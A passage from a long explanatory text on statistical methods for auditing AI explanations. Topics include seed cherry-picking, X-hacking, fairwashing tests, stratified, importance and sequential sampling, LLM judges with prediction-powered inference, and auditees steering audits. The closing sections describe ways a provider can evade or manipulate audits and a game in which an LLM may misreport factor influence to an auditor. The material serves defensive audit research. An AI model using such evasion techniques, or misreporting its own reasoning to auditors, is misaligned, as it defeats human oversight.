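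Medical researchers have the same problem when they randomise whole clinics instead of patients. According to *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials*, a trial with five clinics per arm can't reach 80% power to detect an effect of half a standard deviation if more than 7.9% of the variance lies between clinics, no matter how many patients each clinic has.

### How much runs differ in practice

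In machine learning, the variation between training runs is often larger than the sampling error. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image generator from 25 seeds, drew ten sets of images from each trained model, and scored each set for realism. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.438 between training runs and 0.137 between sets from the same run. Drawing ten times as many images per set would cut the variation between sets by a factor of about 3.2 but would not reduce the variation between runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a similar result for a language model. The sampling error on a benchmark of 1,000 questions was ±3.4 points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice as large.

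The feature weights in a SHAP explanation can also vary for the same model and input (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026), because the usual software estimates them from random samples.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored four variants of a sparse autoencoder, each trained from three seeds, on 34 metrics. The differences between variants clearly exceeded chance on only seven metrics. On nine others, a different variant won with each seed, so a company that trained each variant once could have reported almost any of them as the best without breaking a rule.

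Chanin also gives a rule for comparing two single runs. The auditor repeats the procedure five times and counts a difference only if it is more than 3.93 times the standard deviation of the scores. With the bank's standard deviation of 0.2, the difference would have to be more than about 0.79, almost eight times the shift the auditor is looking for.

### The seed experiments

Hinns and colleagues measured the effect of selection directly. They used DiCE, the generator from the earlier examples, to explain a random forest's predictions on the Adult census data. In one setting DiCE could change any feature, and in the other only non-sensitive ones. For each setting, they did 50 runs with different model seeds and 50 with different generator seeds, or 200 runs in total. Every run explained predictions for the same 500 people.

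Pairing the runs by seed gave 100 comparisons. In 25 of them, the restricted run changed fewer features on average than the unrestricted run. An auditor who assumed that the run with more changes was the manipulated one would have been wrong in those 25 cases.

The restriction usually had an effect, since a 75 to 25 split is much more lopsided than chance would normally produce if it made no difference. If paired runs vary independently and the scores follow a normal distribution, that split corresponds to a shift of about 0.95 between-run standard deviations. The auditor would then need only 18 runs per group to detect it. With a single disclosed run, the chance of detecting it would be about 16%. Paired runs that share a seed may move together, which would make the shift smaller and harder to detect. Hinns and colleagues call cherry-picked explanations statistically indistinguishable from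 ordinary ones, which is fair for a single run but too strong for a hundred.

Changing the generator's seed moved the scores more than changing the model's seed did, so fixing the model's seed would not have removed much of the variation. Switching between DiCE's search methods moved the scores more than changing the seed of its random search. Even a provider whose method involves no chance can therefore try several methods and report one.

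### Why selection need not lower quality

Forbidding some changes can improve the score because most generators try a limited number of candidates and then stop. An exhaustive search could never do better with fewer options, since every explanation open to the restricted search is also open to the unrestricted one. DiCE's random search stops at the first candidate that works. If it can't change the sensitive features, it may waste fewer attempts on changes that have little effect, and so find a short explanation sooner. Hinns and colleagues point out that a smaller search space is easier to search well under a fixed computing budget.

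When a provider picks among finished runs, the effect on quality depends on how closely quality is correlated with the trait it selects for. The most extreme of 50 runs lies on average 2.25 standard deviations from the mean. If the bank picks the run that mentions gender least, and the correlation between mentions of gender and the number of changed features is −0.22, the chosen run changes about 0.22 × 2.25 × 0.2 = 0.1 more features than average, which is the shift in the worked example. If the correlation were zero, quality would not shift, and the selection could not be detected from the quality score with any number of runs. The chosen run would look better than average if the correlation were positive.

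### Choosing the criterion afterwards

A provider can also keep the explanations it likes and change the reason it gives for choosing them. This counts as omittance, and Hinns and colleagues illustrate it with the five candidate loan explanations from earlier. Counting changed features puts e1 first, but the provider would rather report e3, which does not change the applicant's gender. So it says it ranks explanations by distance instead.

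The distance uses features rescaled to run from 0 to 1 over the applicant and the five candidates. Incomes span €10,000 and ages span five years, so a difference of either size counts as 1, as does a change of gender or contract. The distance is √(0.1² + 1² + 0.2²) = 1.025 for e3 and √(0.3² + 1²) = 1.044 for e1.

| Candidate | Features changed | Rank by features changed | Distance | Rank by distance |
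|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 2 | 1 | 1.044 | 2 |
| e2 | 3 | 2 | 1.500 | 4 |
| e3 | 3 | 3 | 1.025 | 1 |
| e4 | 3 | 4 | 1.470 | 3 |
| e5 | 4 | 5 | 1.803 | 5 |

An auditor would find it hard to object to using distance, which is a standard criterion and avoids the ties that come with counting features. In the census example, an audit using distance also exposed the provider after checking at most ten people.

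The ranking is fragile, though. Adding a sixth candidate with an income of €40,000 and a permanent contract widens the income range from €10,000 to €15,000. The distance of e1 then falls to 1.020 and that of e3 to 1.022, so e1 ranks first again, even though neither explanation has changed. An auditor can therefore ask where the scaling came from. A range fixed in advance from the whole population would leave the provider less room to influence the ranking than one computed from each applicant's own candidates.

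More instances do help against this kind of omittance, because the same criterion has to work for every applicant. If a criterion's top-ranked explanation avoids gender for 90% of applicants, it does so for all of 50 random applicants only 0.5% of the time. A provider who can choose from 20 such criteria after seeing the explanations has about a 10% chance that at least one works for all 50, if the criteria succeed or fail independently. A criterion that systematically penalises changes of gender would work for any number of applicants, but the auditor can see that bias in the formula.

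### When every explanation is admissible

All of this assumes that the auditor knows roughly which models and methods the provider could have used. Hinns and colleagues prove that cherry-picking is undetectable when there are no limits on models, methods or criterion. Every conceivable explanation has some method that produces it, such as one that always outputs that explanation. To clear the provider, the auditor would therefore have to show that no conceivable explanation ranks above the reported one, which no finite procedure can do in general.

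If the criterion is known but the models and methods are unrestricted, "With €1 more income you would have got the loan" becomes admissible in the loan example, because some possible model would approve the applicant at that income. It changes one feature, so it beats all five real candidates, and a bank that honestly reported e1 would fail. The definition is useless here because it fails nearly everyone, whether or not they hid anything. An auditor has to fix the set of admissible explanations for the check to be informative.

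Even with that set fixed, an auditor needs only one better explanation to catch a provider, but must score every candidate to clear one. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of candidates is finite. The four loan features have about 29 million combinations if incomes are in whole euros up to 100,000 and ages run from 18 to 90, and a computer can score them all. Ten features with 100 values each have 10²⁰ combinations, and scoring them at a billion a second would take about 3,000 years.

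An auditor who can rerun the method may settle for a weaker claim. If none of 300 new random seeds produces a better explanation than the one the applicant reported, then by the rule of three at most about 1% of seeds would produce a better one. This is the usual calculation applied to runs instead of instances, and the result applies only to that applicant.

Restricting the class of models lets the auditor also check whether the letters are consistent with that class. Hinns and colleagues do this with the VC dimension, the largest number of points that can be arranged so that models in the class can label them in every possible way. For linear models with two features, it is three. If the letters together imply a pattern too complex for the stated class, at least one of them can't have come from a model in that class.

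Two letters can be enough to disprove the bank's claim that it uses the linear model described earlier, which can't favour one gender at low incomes and the other at high ones. The claim is false if a woman earning €40,000 reads in her letter that she would have got the loan as a man, and a man earning €60,000 reads in his that he would have got it as a woman.

The remedy is only partial. The check can detect a false statement about the model, but it can't detect selection among true explanations. Letters that come from a linear model never contradict a linear model, however selectively the bank chose them. The check is also of little use for random forests or large neural networks, which can fit almost any pattern. Retail banks often use linear scorecards by custom, but Hinns and colleagues note that the law doesn't require them to.

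### Choosing the model for its explanation

A provider can also choose a model because of the explanation it produces. Sharma, Mukherjee and colleagues (*X-Hacking*, 2024, published at ICML 2025) tested how often this is possible on 23 public datasets. They used SHAP on 100 test instances to find the most important feature in a baseline model, a standard random forest. Then they looked for more accurate models in which that feature was no longer among the top three.

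An hour of ordinary automated model search found no such model for about a third of the 23 datasets. For a similar share, almost every more accurate model qualified. A deliberate search found one within an hour for 15 of the datasets, and in under six minutes for 14 of those. When the test was extended to the top four features of each dataset, 12 hours of searching found no acceptable model for 20 of the 92 features.

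Computing SHAP on 10,000 instances instead of 100 would measure each model's feature weights more precisely, but the weights would still come from the model the company picked.

A feature is more vulnerable to this when other features duplicate its information. If job title carries most of the same information as income, one model can rely on job title and another on income with about equal accuracy. In simulations, Sharma and colleagues could reverse a feature's apparent effect without losing accuracy only when other features contained the same information. An auditor worried about gender can therefore start by testing how well the other features predict gender.

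These results show that companies have this choice, but Sharma and colleagues present no evidence that anyone exploits it. The interpretation also depends on the baseline. Where nearly every model more accurate than the standard random forest ranks the feature lower than it does, a company that reports one of those models is reporting the typical result, and the random forest is the exception.

Comparing predictions won't necessarily show that a company passed over another model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) found that models with equivalent predictions can produce different advice about which features a person should change, and by how much.

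Sharma and colleagues suggest that an auditor with the raw data should train many plausible models, compute the same explanation for each, and see where the reported one falls among them. A value in the extreme tail is a warning sign. The result depends on how well the auditor's models represent those a sensible company would have tried.

The same idea detects the bank's selection from 50 runs much better than the quality score did. An auditor with the code can make many new runs on the same applicants, count how often the letters from each run mention gender, and flag the bank if its run falls in the lowest 5%. An honest bank that ran the software once has a 5% chance of being flagged, while a bank that picked the lowest of 50 runs has a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). If the bank tried only five runs, the chance is 23%. The test improves on the quality score's 8% because it measures what the bank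 selected for instead of a side effect, but the auditor has to be able to guess what that was.

### Explanations that look fairer than the model

Fairwashing means giving an explanation that makes a model look fairer than it is. In this research, the explanation is usually a surrogate, a simple model such as a short decision tree that imitates the real one. Its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two models give the same output. *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021) found that fidelity alone doesn't reveal fairwashing, and suggested that low fidelity in particular subgroups might.

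Shamsabadi, Yaghini and colleagues, in *Washing The Unwashable*, turned a version of this idea into a test. They measure unfairness as the difference between two groups' approval rates. Here is an invented example with equal numbers of men and women:

| | Bank's model | Honest surrogate | Fairwashed surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men approved | 60% | 58% | 50% |
| Women approved | 40% | 42% | 50% |
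| Difference | 20 points | 16 points | 0 |
| Fidelity, for men and for women | – | 90% | 86% |
| Agreement on men the bank approved | – | 90% | 80% |
| Agreement on women the bank approved | – | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement on men the bank rejected | – | 90% | 95% |
| Agreement on women the bank rejected | – | 90% | 80% |

The honest surrogate also makes the bank look four points fairer. Shamsabadi and colleagues prove that an imperfect surrogate that is equally accurate for both groups will always make an unfair model look fairer. If *G* is the real difference in approval rates between the groups, *T* is the share of the bank's approvals that the surrogate also approves, and *F* is the share of the bank's rejections that the surrogate approves, then the surrogate understates the difference by *G* × (1 + *F* − *T*). Here that is 20 × (1 + 0.1 − 0.9) = 4 points. So a surrogate that looks fairer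 than the model isn't proof of manipulation.

The fairwashed surrogate has the same fidelity for men and women, so comparing overall fidelity between the groups would miss the fairwashing. The difference appears only when the auditor separates approvals from rejections. The test does this and combines the differences into one number, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two groups have identical rates and about 0.23 for the fairwashed surrogate in the table. The auditor reports fairwashing if the divergence exceeds a chosen threshold.

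Choosing the threshold is the hard part. The team tried the test on COMPAS, Adult and a set of bank marketing records, using about 1,000, 8,000 and 6,800 people per audit and ten random splits of each dataset. For one COMPAS model with a difference of 21.4 points between groups, a threshold of 0.2 would still let through a surrogate with no difference at all. At 0.1, the fairest surrogate that could pass had a difference of 10.7 points. But mildly fairwashed surrogates for the same model already averaged about 0.1, so the stricter threshold would flag roughly half of them. On the marketing data, the same kind of model and surrogate averaged 0.033 with mild fairwashing and 0.036 with much stronger fairwashing, while repetitions varied by about 0.02, so no threshold would separate the two well.

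This kind of manipulation becomes easier to detect with more instances, unlike selection among runs. An auditor needs about 73 approved men and 73 approved women to tell 80% agreement from 95% with 80% power at the 5% significance level. At the approval rates in the table, that takes roughly 300 applicants. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studied manipulated data samples instead of explanations and also found that sample size mattered. On one dataset, the manipulation escaped detection when the sample was 10% of the data, but not when it was 20%.

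*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (Rawal, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) offers a different check for explanations that rank features. The check tries to predict the model's decision for each person from its decisions on people with similar values of the top-ranked feature. If the explanation is right, the predictions should be accurate. The check uses only real cases, so it avoids the unrealistic inputs that can mislead an auditor who makes up queries.

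They tested it on models that decided by race or gender alone but caused SHAP or LIME, a similar method, to name a harmless feature instead. In all ten settings, across three datasets, the check gave the true explanation a better score than the false one. Two older measures, which alter a feature and measure how much the output changes, got 10 of their 20 comparisons wrong. Even if the ten settings were a random sample of possible manipulations, ten successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. But the settings were all variations on one manipulation. A model that relies on a single feature is also the easiest case, because that feature predicts its decisions almost perfectly. The true explanation will have a much smaller lead when a model combines gender with 20 other features.

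## Choosing which instances to test

Most of the sample sizes so far are for simple random sampling, in which the auditor is equally likely to check every instance. The auditor estimates the failure rate as the share of the sample that fails. The method doesn't rely on a theory about where the failures are, so it still works if the auditor's theory is wrong. But most of the checks are on instances that were unlikely to fail.

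An auditor who knows more about the population can often do better:

| Situation | Design |
|---|---|
| Failures probably concentrate in a known group | Stratified sampling |
| A cheap score suggests which instances will fail | Importance sampling |
| Checks are expensive and the answer may be clear early | Sequential testing |
| Several explanations belong to the same question | Clustered sampling |
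| A cheap automatic judge can grade everything | Prediction-powered inference |

Each design changes the formula for the estimate or its margin of error. Many mistakes come from adopting a design but keeping the old formula.

### Sampling each group separately

Suppose a bank's explanation software handles irregular incomes badly. Of 20,000 rejected applicants, 1,000 (5%) are self-employed, and 40% of their explanations fail the check, while no other applicants' explanations do. The overall failure rate is 2%, so by the detection formula a simple random sample needs 149 instances for a 95% chance of catching a failure. A random sample of self-employed applicants needs only six.

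Six checks are an efficient way to find one failure, but they provide no evidence about the other 19,000 people. Even if all six explanations passed, the failure rate among the self-employed could be as high as 39%.

Stratified sampling covers everyone. The auditor divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each. If stratum *h* makes up a share *W*ₕ of the population and a share *f*ₕ of its sample fails, then

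estimated failure rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *f*ₕ.

The auditor is free to sample some strata more heavily than others, because the shares *W*ₕ put each stratum back in proportion. Neyman allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives the smallest margin of error for a fixed number of checks. It makes each stratum's sample size proportional to

*W*ₕ × √(*p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ)),

where *p*ₕ is the auditor's guess at the stratum's failure rate, perhaps from a pilot or last year's audit. Large strata get more checks, and so do strata where the result of a check is hard to predict.

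Suppose the auditor has 300 checks and guesses, correctly, that 40% of explanations fail for the self-employed and 1% for everyone else:

| Design | Self-employed | Others | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 15 | about 285 | 0.98 points |
| Strata in proportion to their size | 15 | 285 | 0.84 points |
| Neyman allocation | 62 | 238 | 0.69 points |

A simple random sample would need about 600 instances to match the last row. A wrong guess about the failure rates makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. If both groups actually fail at 3%, the estimate from the Neyman sample has about 15% more variance than one from a simple random sample.

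Guessing that a stratum never fails is more dangerous, because the formula then gives it no checks and the auditor can't find out that the guess was wrong. Every stratum should get some minimum number of checks.

Sampling a suspicious group heavily also changes the bounds an auditor can report when no instance fails. If all 300 instances pass, a simple random sample gives an upper bound of 1.0% on the failure rate for the whole population. The Neyman sample gives a looser bound of 1.2% because it includes fewer of the other 95% of people, but it lowers the separate bound for the self-employed from 18% to 4.7%. The better choice depends on whether the auditor wants to make claims about applicants in general or about each group.

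### Drawing suspicious instances more often

Importance sampling takes the same idea down to individual instances. The auditor gives each instance *i* its own probability *q*ᵢ of coming up on any draw. In a population of *N*, with *y*ᵢ equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimate is

(1/*n*) × Σ *y*ᵢ / (*N* × *q*ᵢ).

The sum runs over the *n* draws. An instance that is ten times as likely to be drawn as it would be in a simple random sample gets a tenth of the weight.

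Without the weights, the estimate is badly biased. In the bank example, only the self-employed have failures and the true rate is 2%. If half of the draws are self-employed applicants, 20% of all draws will fail, which is ten times the true rate. With weights, each of those failures counts as 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the estimate averages 2%.

Failures among the instances that looked safe can make the estimate nearly useless in any single audit, even though it is right on average. If the auditor draws 99% of the sample from the self-employed, a failure anywhere else has a weight of 95. In a sample of 100, one such failure would raise the estimate by 95 percentage points, but most samples would contain none.

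As a simple precaution, the auditor can make a fixed share γ of the draws uniformly at random and use suspicion scores to guide only the rest. No weight can then exceed 1/γ. If the scores direct the other draws away from every failure, only the uniform draws can find one, so after a clean sample the auditor has to divide the usual upper bound by γ. With γ at 0.2, 300 clean draws support a bound of 5%, compared with 1% for a simple random sample. Importance sampling is therefore good for finding failures and for measuring a rate that isn't tiny, but poor for certifying that there are almost none. The source of the suspicion scores also matters, since a rule based on the provider's own report lets the provider influence what gets checked.

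### A crowdsourced study of neuron explanations

*Beyond Top Activations* (2026), by Oikarinen, Yan and two colleagues, applies importance sampling to explanations of neurons in image models. Top-activation checks can't detect explanations that are too broad, so the team wanted to score each explanation by its correlation with the neuron over a whole dataset. Correlation is one of the five scores that passed both sanity tests Oikarinen and colleagues had devised earlier.

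Paying people to say which of the dataset's 50,000 images show the concept costs about $600 for one explanation of one neuron, and nearly $1 million for a few thousand neurons. A small uniform sample would be cheaper but would usually contain no examples of a rare concept.

The ideal design would draw each image in proportion to its contribution to the correlation, which is the size of the product of the neuron's activation and the concept label, each measured relative to its average. Nobody knows the labels before the study, so the team used estimates from SigLIP, a low-compute model that scores how well a text fits an image, and made 20% of the draws uniformly. In simulations, this method needed about one-thirteenth as many images as uniform sampling for the same accuracy.

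The gain depends on how well SigLIP recognises the concept. The supplement to *Beyond Top Activations* breaks down the average error in the correlation, with 180 images per neuron, by SigLIP's AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

| SigLIP's AUROC | Neurons | Error with uniform sampling | Error with guided sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
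| 0.8 to 0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95 to 0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

A nearly worthless guide did no harm here, probably in part because the design also favours images with strong activations, which the auditor knows exactly. Sampling by activation alone also clearly beat uniform sampling.

The raters were a separate source of error. The team recruited them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and estimated that they got about 23% of their answers wrong. At that error rate, most "yes" answers for a rare concept are mistakes. The team used Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the concept is present, rather than taking a majority vote of three raters, which treats two yeses and a no as a firm yes. If the concept is present in 5% of images beforehand, three yeses raise the probability to about 66%, while two yeses and a no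 raise it to only 15%. SigLIP can also provide the starting probability for each image. Combining ratings this way cut the number of ratings needed by a factor of about three.

The team tested both techniques in a simulation with 23% wrong answers and on Mechanical Turk, with ten neurons, 600 images per neuron and nine raters per image. Together the techniques reduced the cost about 40-fold. The main study tested five explanation methods on 100 neurons in each of two networks, for a total of 1,000 explanations. With 180 images and three raters for each, it cost $2,160 instead of about $90,000.

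The best method, Linear Explanations, reached an average correlation of only 0.21, and the next best reached 0.15. This lead is less secure than it appears, because the team used SigLIP's guesses as the starting point for the ratings, and the winning version of Linear Explanations also relies on SigLIP. When the team left SigLIP out of the rating step, Linear Explanations no longer had a statistically significant lead over its closest competitor, CLIP-Dissect, in either network (*p* = 0.06 and 0.43). Replacing SigLIP with its successor, SigLIP 2, gave similar results, but the two models may well share blind spots. An auditor would do better to use a guide model unrelated to the method being tested.

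At $2.16 per explanation, the team expected the measured correlation to be off by 20% to 25%. That error is acceptable for an average over 100 neurons, but it makes the measurement weak evidence about any particular neuron. With a budget of fewer than 100 ratings per explanation, SigLIP alone did as well as people. Combining SigLIP with human ratings was best between 100 and 1,000 ratings, and human ratings alone were best above that.

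### Stopping early

The designs so far fix the number of checks in advance. In sequential testing, the auditor checks instances one at a time and decides after each whether to continue.

The simplest version stops at the first failure. An auditor using the 59-instance plan can do this without changing the result, because a single failure already decides it. If a fifth of the explanations fail, the audit ends after five checks on average. However, reporting a failure rate of 1 in 10 because the first failure came at instance 10 uses a method that overestimates the rate on average, since early failures produce very large estimates. If the true rate is 5%, such estimates average about 16%.

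Stopping at the first good result is worse, for the same reason that switching from the 59-instance plan to the 93-instance one midway is. An auditor who recalculates the ordinary 95% upper bound after every instance, and issues a certificate as soon as it drops below 5%, is in effect switching plans again and again. If the true failure rate is exactly 5%, the chances of a wrong certificate add up:

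| Instances checked | Failures allowed at this point | Chance that the provider has a certificate by now |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 4.8% |
| 93 | 1 | 7.5% |
| 124 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 153 | 3 | 10.6% |

By 153 instances, the error rate is more than twice the rate stated on the certificate, and it keeps rising for as long as the auditor continues testing.

Abraham Wald solved this problem in the 1940s with the sequential probability ratio test. The auditor chooses an acceptable failure rate, say 1%, and an unacceptable one, say 5%. The test tracks the ratio of the probability of the results so far at a 5% failure rate to their probability at 1%. The ratio starts at 1, and each failure multiplies it by 0.05/0.01 = 5, while each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. To keep the risk of each kind of wrong decision at about 5%, the auditor rejects the provider when the ratio reaches 19 and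 accepts it when the ratio falls to 1/19.

The test accepts a provider after 72 passes in a row, and each failure raises the number of passes needed by 39. Two failures in the first eight instances are enough for rejection. The test takes about 110 instances on average if the true failure rate is 1% and about 80 if it is 5%, whereas the smallest fixed plan with the same risks takes 181. It takes longer for providers between those rates, averaging about 155 instances at 2.5%, and an unlucky audit can take far longer than the average.

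Later work treats Wald's ratio as a bet. To show that the failure rate is below 5%, the auditor starts with an imaginary €1. Each pass multiplies the money by 0.99/0.95 = 1.042, and each failure multiplies it by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2. If the true rate is 5%, the bet is fair, and if it is higher, the auditor loses money on average. In both cases, Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching €20 to at most 5%. So if the money reaches €20, the auditor can rule out a failure rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, no matter how often they checked the results or why they stopped testing. *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting* (2026) traces this approach to Wald and the statistician Herbert Robbins.

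An auditor who wants to be able to look at the results at any time needs 73 passes in a row to reach €20, 14 more than the 59-instance plan needs. The 59-instance plan is the same game, except that the auditor bets all the money on a pass each time. This reaches €20 sooner, but one failure bankrupts the auditor, while a more cautious bettor can recover. An auditor who plays the game against every possible failure rate at once gets an upper bound on the failure rate that stays valid at every look.

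Recent work applies such bets to AI models. *Global Sequential Testing for Multi-Stream Auditing* (2026) deals with data that arrive in several streams. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), Zhou, Vossler and colleagues let the auditor choose what to test next based on earlier results. They note that practitioners often test only 10 to 50 cases and decide as they go.

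An auditor can use a sample collected like this to test whether any group containing at least 5% of the cases falls below a required standard. At each step, the auditor picks a suspicious group, draws a random case from it, and bets that the case will fail. Because the auditor looks for hard cases, the sample can't be used to estimate the average failure rate.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on a language-model pipeline that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as housing and substance use, from clinical notes. The pipeline produces answers rather than explanations, but the test works on any output that can be marked pass or fail. The pipeline agreed with human annotators in 88% of 2,268 comparisons, and agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories of fact. The required standard was 83%, so the pipeline would have passed on its average. An automated auditor that wasn't given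 the categories learned to concentrate on the worst ones. It needed fewer notes to show that the pipeline fell below the standard in some categories than an auditor that spread its checks evenly over them all.

In simulations with a planted weakness, an auditor that already knew where to look needed only 15 to 25 cases. Auditors that spread their checks evenly often passed models that had the weakness. Zhou and colleagues prove that a pass certifies the whole model only if the auditor's strategy is guaranteed to find a failing group eventually if one exists. Few human auditors could guarantee that, so a pass usually depends as much on where the auditor looked as on the model.

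### Several explanations of one question

Checking several explanations of the same question is often cheaper than finding new questions. But, as with the solver agent's judgements, results in such a cluster may well go together, so the extra checks add less information. The design effect measures the loss:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ,

where *m* is the number of explanations per question and ρ is the correlation between the results of two explanations of the same question. Dividing the number of checks by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

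Suppose an auditor checks ten explanations of each of 100 questions, the overall failure rate is 10% and ρ is 0.3. If one explanation fails, another explanation of the same question has a 37% chance of failing. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7, so the 1,000 checks give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The standard error is 1.8 percentage points, while the ordinary formula would give 0.9. Checking 100 explanations of each question would raise the effective sample size only to about 326, and no number of explanations per question could raise it above 100/0.3 ≈ 333.

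If new questions cost nothing, one explanation of each is best. Otherwise, the most economical number of explanations per question is

√( (cost of a new question / cost of one check) × (1 − ρ)/ρ ).

If preparing a question takes 20 minutes, checking an explanation takes five, and ρ is 0.3, this comes to about three.

An auditor who sees no failures can't estimate ρ, so the safe course is to count questions instead of explanations. If all 1,000 explanations of the 100 questions pass, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3%, the same as for 100 instances. An auditor who treated the explanations as 1,000 independent instances would certify a bound of 0.3%.

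### A cheap judge and a few careful checks

Companies increasingly use language models to grade the output of other models. Such a judge could grade all 20,000 of the bank's letters overnight, while experts could manage perhaps 200. An estimate based only on the judge's verdicts would be precise, but it may be wrong because the judge can make systematic errors. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes, for example, that language models tend to avoid extreme categories. Using only the experts' verdicts would avoid these errors, but the estimate would be imprecise because they would grade so few letters.

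Angelopoulos and colleagues combined the two in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023). The experts check a random sample, and the auditor uses it to correct the judge:

estimate = judge's failure rate on all letters + (experts' rate − judge's rate, both on the checked sample).

Suppose the judge fails 8% of all the letters. In the random sample of 200, the experts fail ten (5%) and the judge fails 18 (9%). The estimate is 8% + (5% − 9%) = 4%. It is unbiased however bad the judge is, because the judge's errors shift its failure rate by the same amount, on average, in the sample as in the full set, so they cancel.

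The corrected estimate is unbiased, but it can be less precise than the experts' estimate alone. Suppose the judge caught nine of the ten real failures and wrongly failed nine good letters. It would agree with the experts on 95% of the sample, but the corrected estimate would have slightly higher variance than the experts' 5% alone, because the judge's false alarms add as much noise as its correct verdicts remove.

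A refinement called PPI++ scales down the correction by a factor that depends on how closely the judge and experts agree. Here the factor is about 0.5, so the estimate becomes 5% + 0.5 × (8% − 9%) = 4.5%. This estimate, which uses 200 expert checks, is about as precise as one from 346 expert checks alone. With a very large number of judged letters, the fraction by which the number of expert checks needed falls is the square of the correlation between the two sets of verdicts. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes this square as the fraction of the variation that the judge explains. A correlation of 0.9 reduces the number of checks by 81%, the 0.65 in this example reduces it by 42%, and 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

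*No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that PPI++ always improves on careful labels alone, as its creators claimed, only when samples are large. The auditor has to estimate the shrinking factor from the same few expert checks, and errors in that estimate can outweigh the benefit. For normally distributed data, PPI++ helps only if the correlation is above 1/√(*n* − 2), which is 0.24 with 20 expert checks and 0.14 with 50. Pass-or-fail verdicts have a different formula but lead to a similar conclusion. Using the same checks to set the factor and make the estimate also tends to give intervals that are too narrow. The auditor can avoid this by splitting the checks in half and using each half to set the factor for the other, but this raises the required correlation to 0.35 with 20 checks and 0.21 with 50.

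The original paper includes two cases where combining model predictions with careful labels took more labels than using labels alone. In a study of deforestation, the prediction model was crude, and the combined method needed 40 labels to reach a conclusion that took 35 without it. In a study of proteins, the model was good but had predictions for only 1,000 extra cases, and the combined method needed 869 labels instead of 652.

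Current judges aren't always good enough to help much. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people 68% of the time about which of two chatbot answers was better. If both outcomes were equally common and there were no ties, that would be a correlation of about 0.37, enough to reduce the number of human ratings needed by 13%. The paper's remedy is to predict where the judge will agree with people and filter its verdicts accordingly.

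The auditor can also use the judge earlier, to decide which letters the experts should read. In the bank example, half of the letters that the judge failed were real failures, compared with one in 182 of those it passed. If these rates are about right, Neyman allocation would give the experts 74 letters that the judge failed and 126 that it passed. Those 200 checks would give an estimate as precise as about 740 checks from a simple random sample, twice the equivalent number for PPI++. The auditor then has to use the stratified estimate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most prediction-powered methods assume a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier results. An auditor who redirects the experts halfway through therefore needs one of the newer versions that allow for such changes.

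For very rare failures, the judge is useful only in this earlier role. If the experts find no failures in a random sample, there is no correlation to estimate, so PPI++ sets its factor to zero and the judge's 20,000 verdicts do not affect the result.

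## Keeping the provider from steering the audit

Suppose 1,000 of a bank's 20,000 letters, or 5%, would fail an audit. An auditor who draws 59 letters at random has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, but only if the bank can't correct the sampled letters first. The sample will contain about three failing letters, so a bank that knows the sample in advance can pass by correcting those three.

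The formulas so far assume that the sample has nothing to do with the provider's conduct. A provider can break that assumption in several ways:

- It supplies the cases, and leaves out awkward ones or adds easy ones.
- It learns beforehand which cases the auditor will check.
- It gives the auditor different answers from the ones its users get.
- It influences which cases, or which parts of an explanation, the auditor checks.

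Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, cite a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the searches Japanese regulators used to find scam adverts in its public Ad Library. Meta reportedly then ran the same searches and deleted the adverts they turned up. Godinot and colleagues also calculate that, in a fairness audit of 400 people, half from each group, a provider can hide a one-percentage-point difference in approval rates by altering only two decisions.

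*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies a platform that shows its users one model and the auditor another. Asking the audit questions one at a time makes manipulation harder, because the platform can't see them all before answering any. It also lets the auditor use early answers to choose later questions.

### When the explanation decides what gets checked

An auditor can also hand the provider influence by trying to be efficient. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* analyses this as a game between a language model and an auditor. The model answers a question and gives each factor in the input a score from 0 to 1 for how much it influenced the answer. To check a factor, the auditor replaces it a few times (three by default) and records how often the answer changes. If the model reported *p*ⱼ for factor *j* and the answer changed in a share *D*ⱼ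 of the replacements, the model's payoff is

−Σ (*p*ⱼ − *D*ⱼ)²,

summed over the checked factors. The best possible payoff is zero.

Let Δⱼ be the factor's true influence, meaning the probability that a random replacement changes the answer. With *n* replacements, the expected loss on a checked factor is

(*p*ⱼ − Δⱼ)² + Δⱼ(1 − Δⱼ)/*n*.

The first term penalises misreporting. The second is noise, because a few replacements measure the influence only roughly. If the auditor chooses factors without looking at the report, the noise lowers the model's expected score by the same amount whatever it reports, so a truthful report has the best expected score.

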